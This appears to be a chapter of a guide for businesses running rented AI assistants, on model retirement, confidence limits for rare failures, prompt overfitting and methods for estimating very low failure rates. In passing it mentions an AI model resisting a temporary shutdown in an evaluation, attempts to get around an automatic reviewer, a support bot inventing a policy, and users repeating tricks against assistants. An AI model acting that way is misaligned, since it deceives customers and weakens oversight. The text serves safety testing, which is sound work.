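Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied thousands of code changes on GitHub and estimates that 82% of moves away from retired models happened after the shutdown date. The figure was 89% for Anthropic models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. It was 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice, though that service took more work to replace, which may have encouraged planning. Some of these projects were probably no longer in use, so a company with paying customers should do better.

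Some programs hid the failure. One kept running after its model was no longer available and identified every dog as a golden retriever. The shop's software might similarly turn an error into a polite apology. The apology would be useless to customers, but the monitoring would count it as a normal reply.

A replacement model needs the same tests as a new prompt, but the process takes longer. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio took a couple of months to switch models the first time and later cut this to a couple of weeks. A company with no test set could spend all of a 60-day notice period making the switch.

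Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly helping human support agents. They first dropped models that couldn't reliably produce the required format. They then compared the rest on correct answers, "I don't know" replies, style and speed, and allowed for errors by the automatic judge.

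Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement. Its rate of correct answers on customer-service questions was an estimated 10 percentage points higher than the old model's, with a 90% interval of 4 to 16. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored slightly higher but cost more and wasn't available in every region. In tests on another candidate, Nova 2 Lite, none of the rewritten prompts was clearly better than the one written for Claude 3 Haiku. The shop should try its existing prompt on a new model before spending weeks writing a new one.

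The judge runs on a rented model too. In one comparison in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a newer Gemini model was a better judge overall but misgraded 5.7% of the items its predecessor had graded correctly. As with the simulated customer, the shop shouldn't replace its judge in the same week it changes the assistant, and should have the new judge regrade the old answers first.

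## What a passed test set says about rare failures

A new version of the shop's assistant could pass 300 tests without a failure and still fail nearly 2,000 customers a month. That figure is based only on the number of tests, and it rises if the tests resemble each other or differ from what customers do.

### No failures in n tests

Assume for now that the 300 tests are a random sample of the shop's traffic, that their results are independent and that the grading is perfect. If the assistant fails in a share *p* of conversations, it passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shop can rule out any *p* that would make a clean run very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of:

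(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit. For small rates it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 tests it is 0.99%, or 1,987 of the shop's 200,000 monthly conversations. Lower limits take far more tests:

| Upper limit | Clean tests needed | Failures a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2,000 |
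| 0.1% | 2,995 | 200 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 20 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 | 2 |

At Red Hat's estimate of 3 cents a conversation, the 300,000 conversations in the last row would cost about $9,000, which some deployers could afford. Finding that many different cases and grading them correctly is much harder. Real customers would take six weeks to supply that many conversations, and the shop would have to leave its assistant unchanged throughout.

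The 1% limit means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 tests at most 5% of the time. It isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower, and it doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 300 tests 74% of the time. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean run should change a tester's mind. After 520 clean tests, the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3.

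A low upper limit on the failure rate per conversation can still allow many failures in total. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates this for unsupervised AI agents. If each action has a 0.5% chance of failing, 1,000 actions will produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. The paper also criticises a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten clean trials leave an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate.

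### When a few tests fail

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the calculation to any number of failures. After *k* failures in *n* tests, the upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k

With no failures, only the first term remains, which is the formula above.

| Failures in 300 tests | Upper limit | Failures a month at that limit | Tests needed for a 1% limit |
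|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2,000 | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 3,100 | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 4,200 | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5,100 | 773 |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed by more than half, and the increase is similar under looser standards. For example, *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs in simulation, requires 45 runs without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, or 77 runs if one fails.

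Many statistics programs report a two-sided interval by default, which has an upper end of 1.2% after 300 tests without a failure, slightly above the 1% given here. A more serious mistake is to fix the one failure, rerun the same 300 cases and report no failures in 300. The shop edited the assistant to pass those cases, so it needs new ones before it can use the first row.

### Where the assumptions fail

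The 300 tests might consist of 30 situations in ten wordings each. An assistant that handles a late gift return correctly in one wording will probably handle it in the other nine, so the nine add less than nine new situations would. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of tests = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of tests per situation, and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

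| ρ | Effective tests | Upper limit after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The correction is approximate. The shop also can't estimate *ρ* from a clean run, because every result is the same, so it has to use results from earlier versions that did fail.

Repeated runs of one case are related in the same way. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and 4 of the prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This result supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw such a response. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the result doesn't give the share of harmful responses, which is what users would encounter. The messages within a conversation aren't independent either.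 In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. The shop should therefore count a conversation of 12 messages as one test.

The limit also applies only to the kind of traffic the tests came from. If none of the 300 conversations is in Chinese, it doesn't cover failures in Chinese. A random sample of last month's conversations mostly avoids this problem, but the shop's stored cases are not a random sample.

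Human supervision can create a less obvious mismatch between an assistant's record and how it would perform alone. Suppose the assistant proposes refunds between $50 and $100, staff approve or reject them, and all 300 approved refunds turn out to be correct. That record doesn't by itself justify raising the assistant's limit to $100. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns that the reviewers may have rejected the bad proposals, in which case the clean record is evidence about the reviewers rather than the assistant. The shop should count each rejected proposal as a failure.

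A limit measured in November may not hold once Christmas gift returns begin, or once the shop changes its return period. If the provider replaces the model, the shop has to start again with fresh runs, as Bensalem and colleagues note. Strictly, it also has to do so after any prompt edit, but it can reasonably keep its old results after correcting a spelling mistake, though not after rewriting its refund rule.

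The calculation doesn't apply to hostile users, because they don't send random messages. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, a user who tries it 100 times has a 9.5% chance of success. The odds are better still for someone who can keep partial progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that attempt dangerous tasks, but the arithmetic also applies to a scammer. Suppose an attack has four steps, and testers have tried each step ten times without success. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the testers can be 97.5% confident that the chance of a complete attack stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the attacker keeps the steps already completed, that limit drops to 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the attacker doesn't improve with practice.

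Red-team results need the same caution. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert as a single trial when each message is adapted to the last reply. If that trial produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate per trial is 95%.

Finally, the grader may miss failures. If it catches 80% of them, the limit after 300 clean verdicts is about 1.2% instead of 1%.

### The best of twenty prompts

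Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts, each with a true pass rate of 90%, on the same 100 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score varies by chance around 90%, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations, or 5.6 points, above 90%. An exact calculation with whole numbers of passes gives 5.2 points.

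The winner will therefore score about 95%, and the shop will think it has halved its failures. But with customers, the prompt will pass 90% of the time, like the other 19. Choosing a prompt based on noisy scores is enough to overfit to the test set, even if the shop is honest and careful.

Real prompts tend to fail on the same cases, so one round of selection usually inflates the score less than it would if their errors were independent. But deployers often reuse a test set for many rounds. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed set of cases. They then compared the final score with accuracy on 600 other cases. The score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 cases in the fixed set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In earlier runs, only 4% to 39%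 of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements. GEPA, the prompt-search program that Nubank used for its judges, also overstated its gain, by as much as 26 points with 16 selection cases.

In other experiments, less of the improvement was lost on new cases. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 automatically edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the cases used to tune them and 5.2 on new ones, so about two-thirds of the improvement carried over.

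When the best of many prompts is chosen by test score, its apparent improvement can be entirely due to chance. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested prompts for detecting toxic comments about eight groups of people and scored each prompt by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. The best of 36 prompts beat the original by 1.9 points. If all 36 had been no better than the original, the best would still have appeared to beat it by 2.7 points on average.

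Four prompts that had produced statistically significant gains in accuracy for the group that fared worst under the original prompt were also tested on two other models. None of the gains held up, and two of the prompts did significantly worse than the original on at least one of the models. A team that has spent months choosing prompts for one model should therefore include its old, simpler prompt when it tests a replacement model.

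### Fresh cases and the reusable holdout

The simplest defence is a held-out set. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 cases not used in the selection. This removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Halving that error would take about four times as many cases.

The new cases should also differ in subject. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) uses held-out tasks on separate topics, which can reveal when a prompt contains answers to the tasks used to tune it. The shop could edit the prompt using conversations about kettles and hold out every conversation about toasters. The paper treats a drop on the held-out tasks as a warning sign, not a precise measure of overfitting.

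Fresh cases run out, because each look at the held-out results can influence the next edit. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to reuse the same held-out set many times. Their method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out cases. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. The author submits a prompt and its score on the ordinary test cases.
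2. The program compares that score with the prompt's score on the held-out cases.
3. If the two are close, the program confirms this and reveals nothing else.
4. If they are far apart, the program reports the overfitting and gives only a score blurred with random noise.

The author learns very little about the held-out cases, so it is hard to fit a prompt to them, even by accident. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the number of times it reports overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. These guarantees are stronger for large sets. With 100 held-out cases, chance alone moves the score by about 3 points, and adding noise makes small differences even harder to see.

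Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, in which the program answers only yes or no. Ten such answers can form at most 1,024 sequences, which limits how much they can influence the author. A small shop can get some of this protection without special software if a colleague keeps the held-out set, runs each finished prompt on it once, and tells the author only whether it passed. The shop should still replace the cases from time to time, since its products and policies change.

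### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

When the shop adds a failure to its test set, that failure is less likely to return unnoticed. After a year the set might contain 300 cases that the assistant once failed and now handles correctly. A perfect score on these cases is expected, because the shop kept repairing the assistant until it passed them. The score therefore puts no upper limit on how often other kinds of failure occur.

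The kinds that have turned up only once are a better guide. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often something not yet seen will appear. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies it to software testing by comparing faults to species. An ecologist who keeps finding insects of which there is only one specimen has probably missed many other species. The Good-Turing estimate is:

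chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, and *n* is the number of observations. Suppose the shop's staff read 2,000 random conversations and find 40 failures:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Wrong return period | 15 |
| Ignored request for a person | 11 |
| False delivery promise | 5 |
| Refund to the wrong card | 3 |
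| Six other kinds, once each | 6 |

The estimate is 6 / 2,000, or 0.3%. At 200,000 conversations a month, about 600 would contain a kind of failure that staff have never seen. If the shop fixed all ten known kinds perfectly, the assistant's failure rate would fall from about 2% to 0.3%, while the rate on the test set built from the 40 failures would be 0%.

With only six kinds seen once, the true share could easily be half or twice the 0.3% estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee, but it is much weaker. For 2,000 observations, it guarantees only that the estimate is within about 11 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Typical errors are far smaller, but the shop shouldn't report 0.3% as a proven limit.

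The estimate also depends on how finely staff divide the failures. If they split "wrong return period" into separate kinds for gifts, Spanish messages and postal strikes, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows a similar effect in motion-sensor data, where dividing 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, sensor angle and intensity increased the share of situations with too little data. The shop should split failures only where they would need different fixes, and keep the categories the same from month to month.

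Böhme adds that the estimate covers only what the tester's method can find. If nobody on the review team reads Chinese, failures in Chinese conversations will be missing from both the table and the estimate. The sample must also be random, because the formula would otherwise describe the wrong population. With a set of hard cases, it would estimate how often new kinds of failure turn up among hard cases.

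### Reading a rate of "under 0.1%"

LinkedIn's published rate of under 0.1% for unsupported claims needs careful reading. Wang and colleagues ran each of their 100 support interactions several times but don't say how many.

Suppose they ran each interaction ten times and found no unsupported claims in the 1,000 answers. If all 1,000 results were independent, the 95% upper limit would be 0.3%, three times the reported figure. If the ten runs of each interaction always gave the same result, there would be only 100 independent results and the limit would be 3%. The actual limit is probably between the two. More runs of the same 100 interactions would reveal more intermittent errors, but they wouldn't show how the assistant handles other questions.

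An answer counted as a failure only if it contained a claim that the retrieved articles didn't support, so a wrong answer copied faithfully from an outdated article would not add to the 0.1%.

The test is much better evidence that the full system improved on the simpler ones than it is of the failure rate on new questions. A system with the basic assistant's rate of 5.3% would have only about a 0.4% chance of completing 100 independent interactions without an unsupported claim. Unsupported claims therefore probably became much rarer on these questions, but the rate on new questions could be well above 0.1%.

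### Hard cases and limits on harm

A deployer may test its assistant only to find and fix faults, with no need to prove a failure rate. Hard cases then reveal many more faults than random ones. In the earlier example of a weighted test set, 100 cases near or past a policy limit produced 30 failures, while 100 routine cases produced 4. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that even models that rarely fail at school mathematics problems make their errors mostly on certain inputs, so testing those inputs more often is efficient. Further statistical work can sometimes turn such results into a failure rate for ordinary inputs.

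A clean result from skilled testers can also be stronger evidence than a single trial suggests. Kaur gives the example of a red-team exercise that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean random tests to shift the odds between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor. The 90% and 10% are invented, so a shop would have to measure how often its own testers succeed. It could give them an old version of the assistant with a known weakness, without telling them what it is, and see how often they find it.

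The shop can also limit the damage from failures it can't count. If 1% of conversations ended in an undeserved $50 refund, it would lose $100,000 a month, and 300 tests without a failure barely rule out that rate. Suppose the refund tool also stops after paying out $2,000 in a day and sends further requests to staff. If someone posts a wording that tricks the assistant, at most 40 refunds of $50 will go out that day before a person looks at the next one. LinkedIn limits how long a failure lasts. When bad data got into its search index, it sent questions to a set of articles known to be safe, which cut the recovery time from hours to minutes.

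Such limits work best when they don't depend on the model they are meant to contain, as with a daily limit written in ordinary code. Bensalem and colleagues warn that if one model runs several layers of checks, a single weakness can make them all fail together.

Code can't limit the harm from bad advice in the same way. If the assistant tells one customer that a kettle with a scorched cord is safe to use, that customer may be hurt before anyone reviews the conversation. The shop should have the assistant give a fixed warning to unplug the appliance and hand these conversations to a person, even if the assistant has passed every test about cords.

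## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 by counting alone takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. Recent methods estimate such rates from hundreds or thousands of runs. Some measure how close the model comes to failing on each input and extrapolate from the worst cases. Others alter the model so that it fails often, then calculate how often the original would fail. Most of these methods need access to the model that a deployer renting it doesn't have.

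### Extrapolating from near misses

Suppose a customer asks whether a kettle with a scorched cord is safe to use, and the assistant correctly says no. If the shop ran the same conversation 1,000 times, the assistant might say yes in ten of them. A single test would probably pass, and the shop would miss the 1% failure rate.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define an input's elicitation probability as the chance that one reply to it contains a given failure. They measure this probability for every input in a small sample, then use the highest values to forecast the highest probability among many more inputs.

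A probability can't exceed 100%, so simply extending a rising line would soon give impossible values. The method therefore converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p* but has no upper limit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a straight line:

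log *S* = *a* × score + *b*

Here *S* is the share of inputs with a higher score, and *a* and *b* come from fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To find the score that one input in *n* exceeds, set *S* to 1/*n*:

−log *n* = *a* × score + *b*

score = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

The paper's final formula has log *n* − *b* instead of log *n* + *b*. The minus sign doesn't follow from the line before it and is probably a misprint.

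Suppose one in 100 of the shop's inputs has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. For simplicity, this example draws the line through just those two points:

| Share of inputs | Elicitation probability they exceed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% (measured) | −1.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% (measured) | −1.53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) | −1.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% (forecast) | −0.72 |

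Each row adds 0.41 to the score. The line has *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −15.58. The formula as printed in the paper would give 99% in the last row instead of 13%.

At 200,000 conversations a month, about two inputs would have more than a 13% chance of causing a failure. If the line holds, the riskiest 2,000 inputs would together cause about ten failures a month, and the riskiest 200 would cause half of those.

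### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a model to write 100,000 requests for each substance. They then used a small sample to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger one, and compared the forecast with the actual maximum. When they used 900 requests to forecast the maximum among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

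Across the worst-input tests, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, the new method's average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

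These tests measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities (its probabilities for the next fragment of text) can calculate this directly. A smaller test, closer to what a deployer could do, sampled 100 to 500 replies per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they covered at most 10,000 requests.

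Another test used 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. A failure was choosing a bad option in a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a temporary shutdown. Forecasts of the highest failure probability were off by an average of five percentage points.

All of these models date from 2024, and a later test on newer open models was less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This wasn't an exact replication, because the failure and the inputs were different, but it suggests that a shop shouldn't treat such a forecast as a safe upper limit.

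The forecast will be too low if risk among the worst inputs rises faster than the fitted line, and it can also be too low if the sample lacks a rare kind of input. Suppose one in 2,000 conversations, or 100 a month, is about a damaged cord. A random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. A line could then fit the sampled questions about returns and late parcels perfectly and still underestimate the risk from the most dangerous conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast, but a deployer can't do this with a rented model.

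### Making the failure common

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure occurs by making it common in an altered model. The tester runs the altered model, counts the failures and gives each one a weight:

weight = chance of this reply in the original model / chance of this reply in the altered model

The sum of the weights, divided by the number of runs, is the estimated failure rate of the original model. Suppose there are two dangerous replies to the question about the scorched cord:

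| Reply | Chance in the original | Chance in the altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's safe to use" | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1/10,000 |
| "Some scorching is normal" | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1/5 |

In 1,000 runs, the altered model writes the first reply about 100 times. The weights of those replies add up to 0.01, and dividing that by the 1,000 runs gives the correct rate for that reply, 1 in 100,000.

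The alteration barely makes the second reply more common, so that reply has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the 1,000 runs. If it doesn't appear, the estimate is 1 in 100,000, a third of the true total. If it appears once, it adds 20 in 100,000, which makes the estimate seven times the true total. The estimates are correct on average, but a single one can be badly wrong when the altered model fails in different ways from the original.

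In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer the model by recording its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the average difference between the two while the model writes its reply. On five open models, their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary runs per request, using 10 to 20 times fewer runs. They needed only 500 runs to estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000.

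### ALE

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the model's own safety training to make failures common. They compare the token probabilities of the model before and after that training, which has made some failure rare. The method then has three steps:

1. Amplify the failure by reversing the change that training made, then pushing the probabilities further in that direction.
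2. Locate a level of amplification at which failures are common but their rate is still rising steadily. An ungraded scan of the model's outputs is enough to choose this level.
3. Estimate the original rate by grading one batch of runs at that level and extrapolating back.

In the paper's main example, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. Both before and after the training, the model typically made no mistakes in 2,000 runs. On the amplification scale, the trained model is at −1 and the untrained model is at 0. At 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12%.

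Extrapolating from 4.5 to −1 requires knowing how quickly the failure rate falls. ALE gets this slope from the 124 failures, though measuring the rate at several levels is also possible. For each failed answer, it calculates how much less likely that exact answer would be with slightly less amplification, then averages the results. If the rate fell by a factor of five per step, for example, 5.5 steps would take it from 12% to about 2 in 100,000.

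Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 combinations of coding task and model version. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the count, including some for rates near 1 in 100,000. The worst estimate was about an eighth of the count.

They also applied importance sampling to the same failures. On one task with a true failure rate of about 12 in 100,000, importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, while ALE's was 1.3 times too high. The amplified model hadn't written any of the faulty programs counted in the true rate. When it reproduced nearly all of them, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and ALE was once five times too high. A tester can't tell which situation applies without a sample of the real failures, so a large gap between the two estimates is a reason to distrust both.

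All of ALE's results come from one fairly small model that wrote short code in response to fixed prompts. The method would need separate tests on long support conversations before a shop could rely on it.

### Other estimators from 2026

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) describes a similar method that mixes a model's token probabilities with those of a less safe version. The method measures the failure rate at several mixtures and fits a line, so it requires more grading than ALE. On Qwen 3 4B, it needed 30 times fewer runs than direct counting.

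Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model until the rare event becomes common, then use importance sampling to estimate the event's probability in the original model. During training, they limit how far the copy drifts from the original, because otherwise it might learn to produce the event in only one or two ways. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct counting for the rarest events, with training included. The events were mostly simple, such as whether certain tokens appeared, and the larger of the two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that the statistics work at very low rates, but weaker evidence that the method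 could estimate how often an assistant gives dangerous advice.

Another approach breaks a rare event into more likely steps. If each of four steps has a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened, the event has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a tester can measure each step with a few hundred runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) does this with the internal activity of very small models. Its method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted for more. For dangerous advice about a scorched cord, the shop should prefer an estimate that is more likely to be too high than too low.

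In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt methods from physics to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful replies to one prompt and add up their exact probabilities. The true rate of harmful replies to that prompt is at least this sum, so the method can prove that a model is too risky but not that it is safe enough.

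Of these 2026 methods, the one in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues) is the easiest to use with a rented model. It sends prompts, scores the replies, and concentrates on prompts similar to those that drew the worst replies. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long replies. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, picked with the help of a second model. The researchers say the rates are useful for comparing models but warn that they don't estimate how common the behavior is in real use.

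### Access to the model

| Method | What it needs | Possible with a rented model? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities, or many replies to each input | Yes, if the worst inputs fail often enough to count |
| Angell and colleagues | The model's weights | No |
| Reichherzer and colleagues (ALE) | All token probabilities from two versions of the model | Rarely |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Token probabilities from the model and a less safe version | Rarely |
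| Yang and colleagues | Weights that the tester can retrain | No |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Token probabilities and internal activity | No |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and replies | Yes, but not as a rate for real customers |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models' weights private. Providers that return token probabilities usually give them for only the few most likely tokens, which isn't enough for ALE. The shop could change its own system prompt to make a failure common, but without token probabilities it couldn't use the resulting failure count to estimate the rate under the original prompt.

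A deployer using an open model has more options because it can download the weights. It would still need someone who can run these methods, and most published tests used models much smaller than a typical commercial one.

### Options for a deployer with a rented model

The shop can still use importance sampling if it changes the mix of inputs instead of the model. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes this version. The shop would run more of the conversations likely to cause the failure, then weight the results by those conversations' share of traffic, as it does with a test set that overrepresents hard cases.

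Suppose 100 of the shop's 200,000 monthly conversations are about damaged cords. The shop collects 100 such conversations and runs the assistant on each one 50 times, which costs $150 at 3 cents a run. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in 2% of the 5,000 runs, the shop should expect about two such failures a month, or 1 in 100,000 conversations. Finding one by random sampling would take 100,000 conversations on average.

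The 5,000 runs cover only 100 conversations. If all the failures come from three of those conversations, the estimate depends heavily on how common conversations like them are. The shop should find out what the three have in common, then look for more like them. The estimate also misses dangerous advice in conversations outside the group, such as one where a customer mentions only a burning smell.

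Repeated runs can reveal many failures that single runs miss. When Angell and colleagues took one reply to each of 313 harmful requests, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. Rephrasing one request raised the model's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Most customers' questions are much less risky than these requests, but a shop that runs one wording of the cord question 5,000 times could still learn very little about other wordings.

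The shop could also extrapolate from repeated runs, as Jones and colleagues do. This works best when the riskiest inputs in the sample fail at least a few percent of the time. In the earlier example, the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 inputs fails about 0.1% of the time, so it would take around 10,000 runs to see ten failures. Running each of the ten riskiest inputs that many times would cost $3,000, and the shop would first have to identify them. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by stopping early on inputs that look safe.

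The model provider has the weights and earlier versions of the model, so it could use almost any of these methods. But it doesn't have the shop's policies, documents or tools. A useful request for an estimate would include the system prompt, a set of dangerous conversations and an exact definition of the failure. A large customer is more likely than a small shop to get an estimate.

Published figures are only a partial substitute. Reichherzer and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer. Before using such a figure, a deployer should ask how many runs it covers, what inputs those runs used and how the provider detected failures.

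### What every estimate depends on

Each method estimates how often a particular grader detects a predefined failure. Reichherzer and colleagues could use code to recognise failures, but the shop would need a judge to recognise dangerous advice. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, even a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies will raise about a hundred false alarms for each real failure, so a person has to check the flagged replies before the shop estimates the rate.

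Most of the tests also used a single prompt and reply, but a customer may not mention the scorched cord until the sixth message. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to whole conversations with a simulated customer, though the estimate would then also depend on how realistic that customer is.

The inputs must resemble those the assistant will receive. Before Cursor's support bot invented its one-device rule, the company could have tried to estimate how often the bot stated a policy that didn't exist. The invented rule would have counted as a failure, but the sample would also have needed messages from customers who were unexpectedly logged out when they switched computers. The company had no reason to include those messages until customers started reporting the problem.
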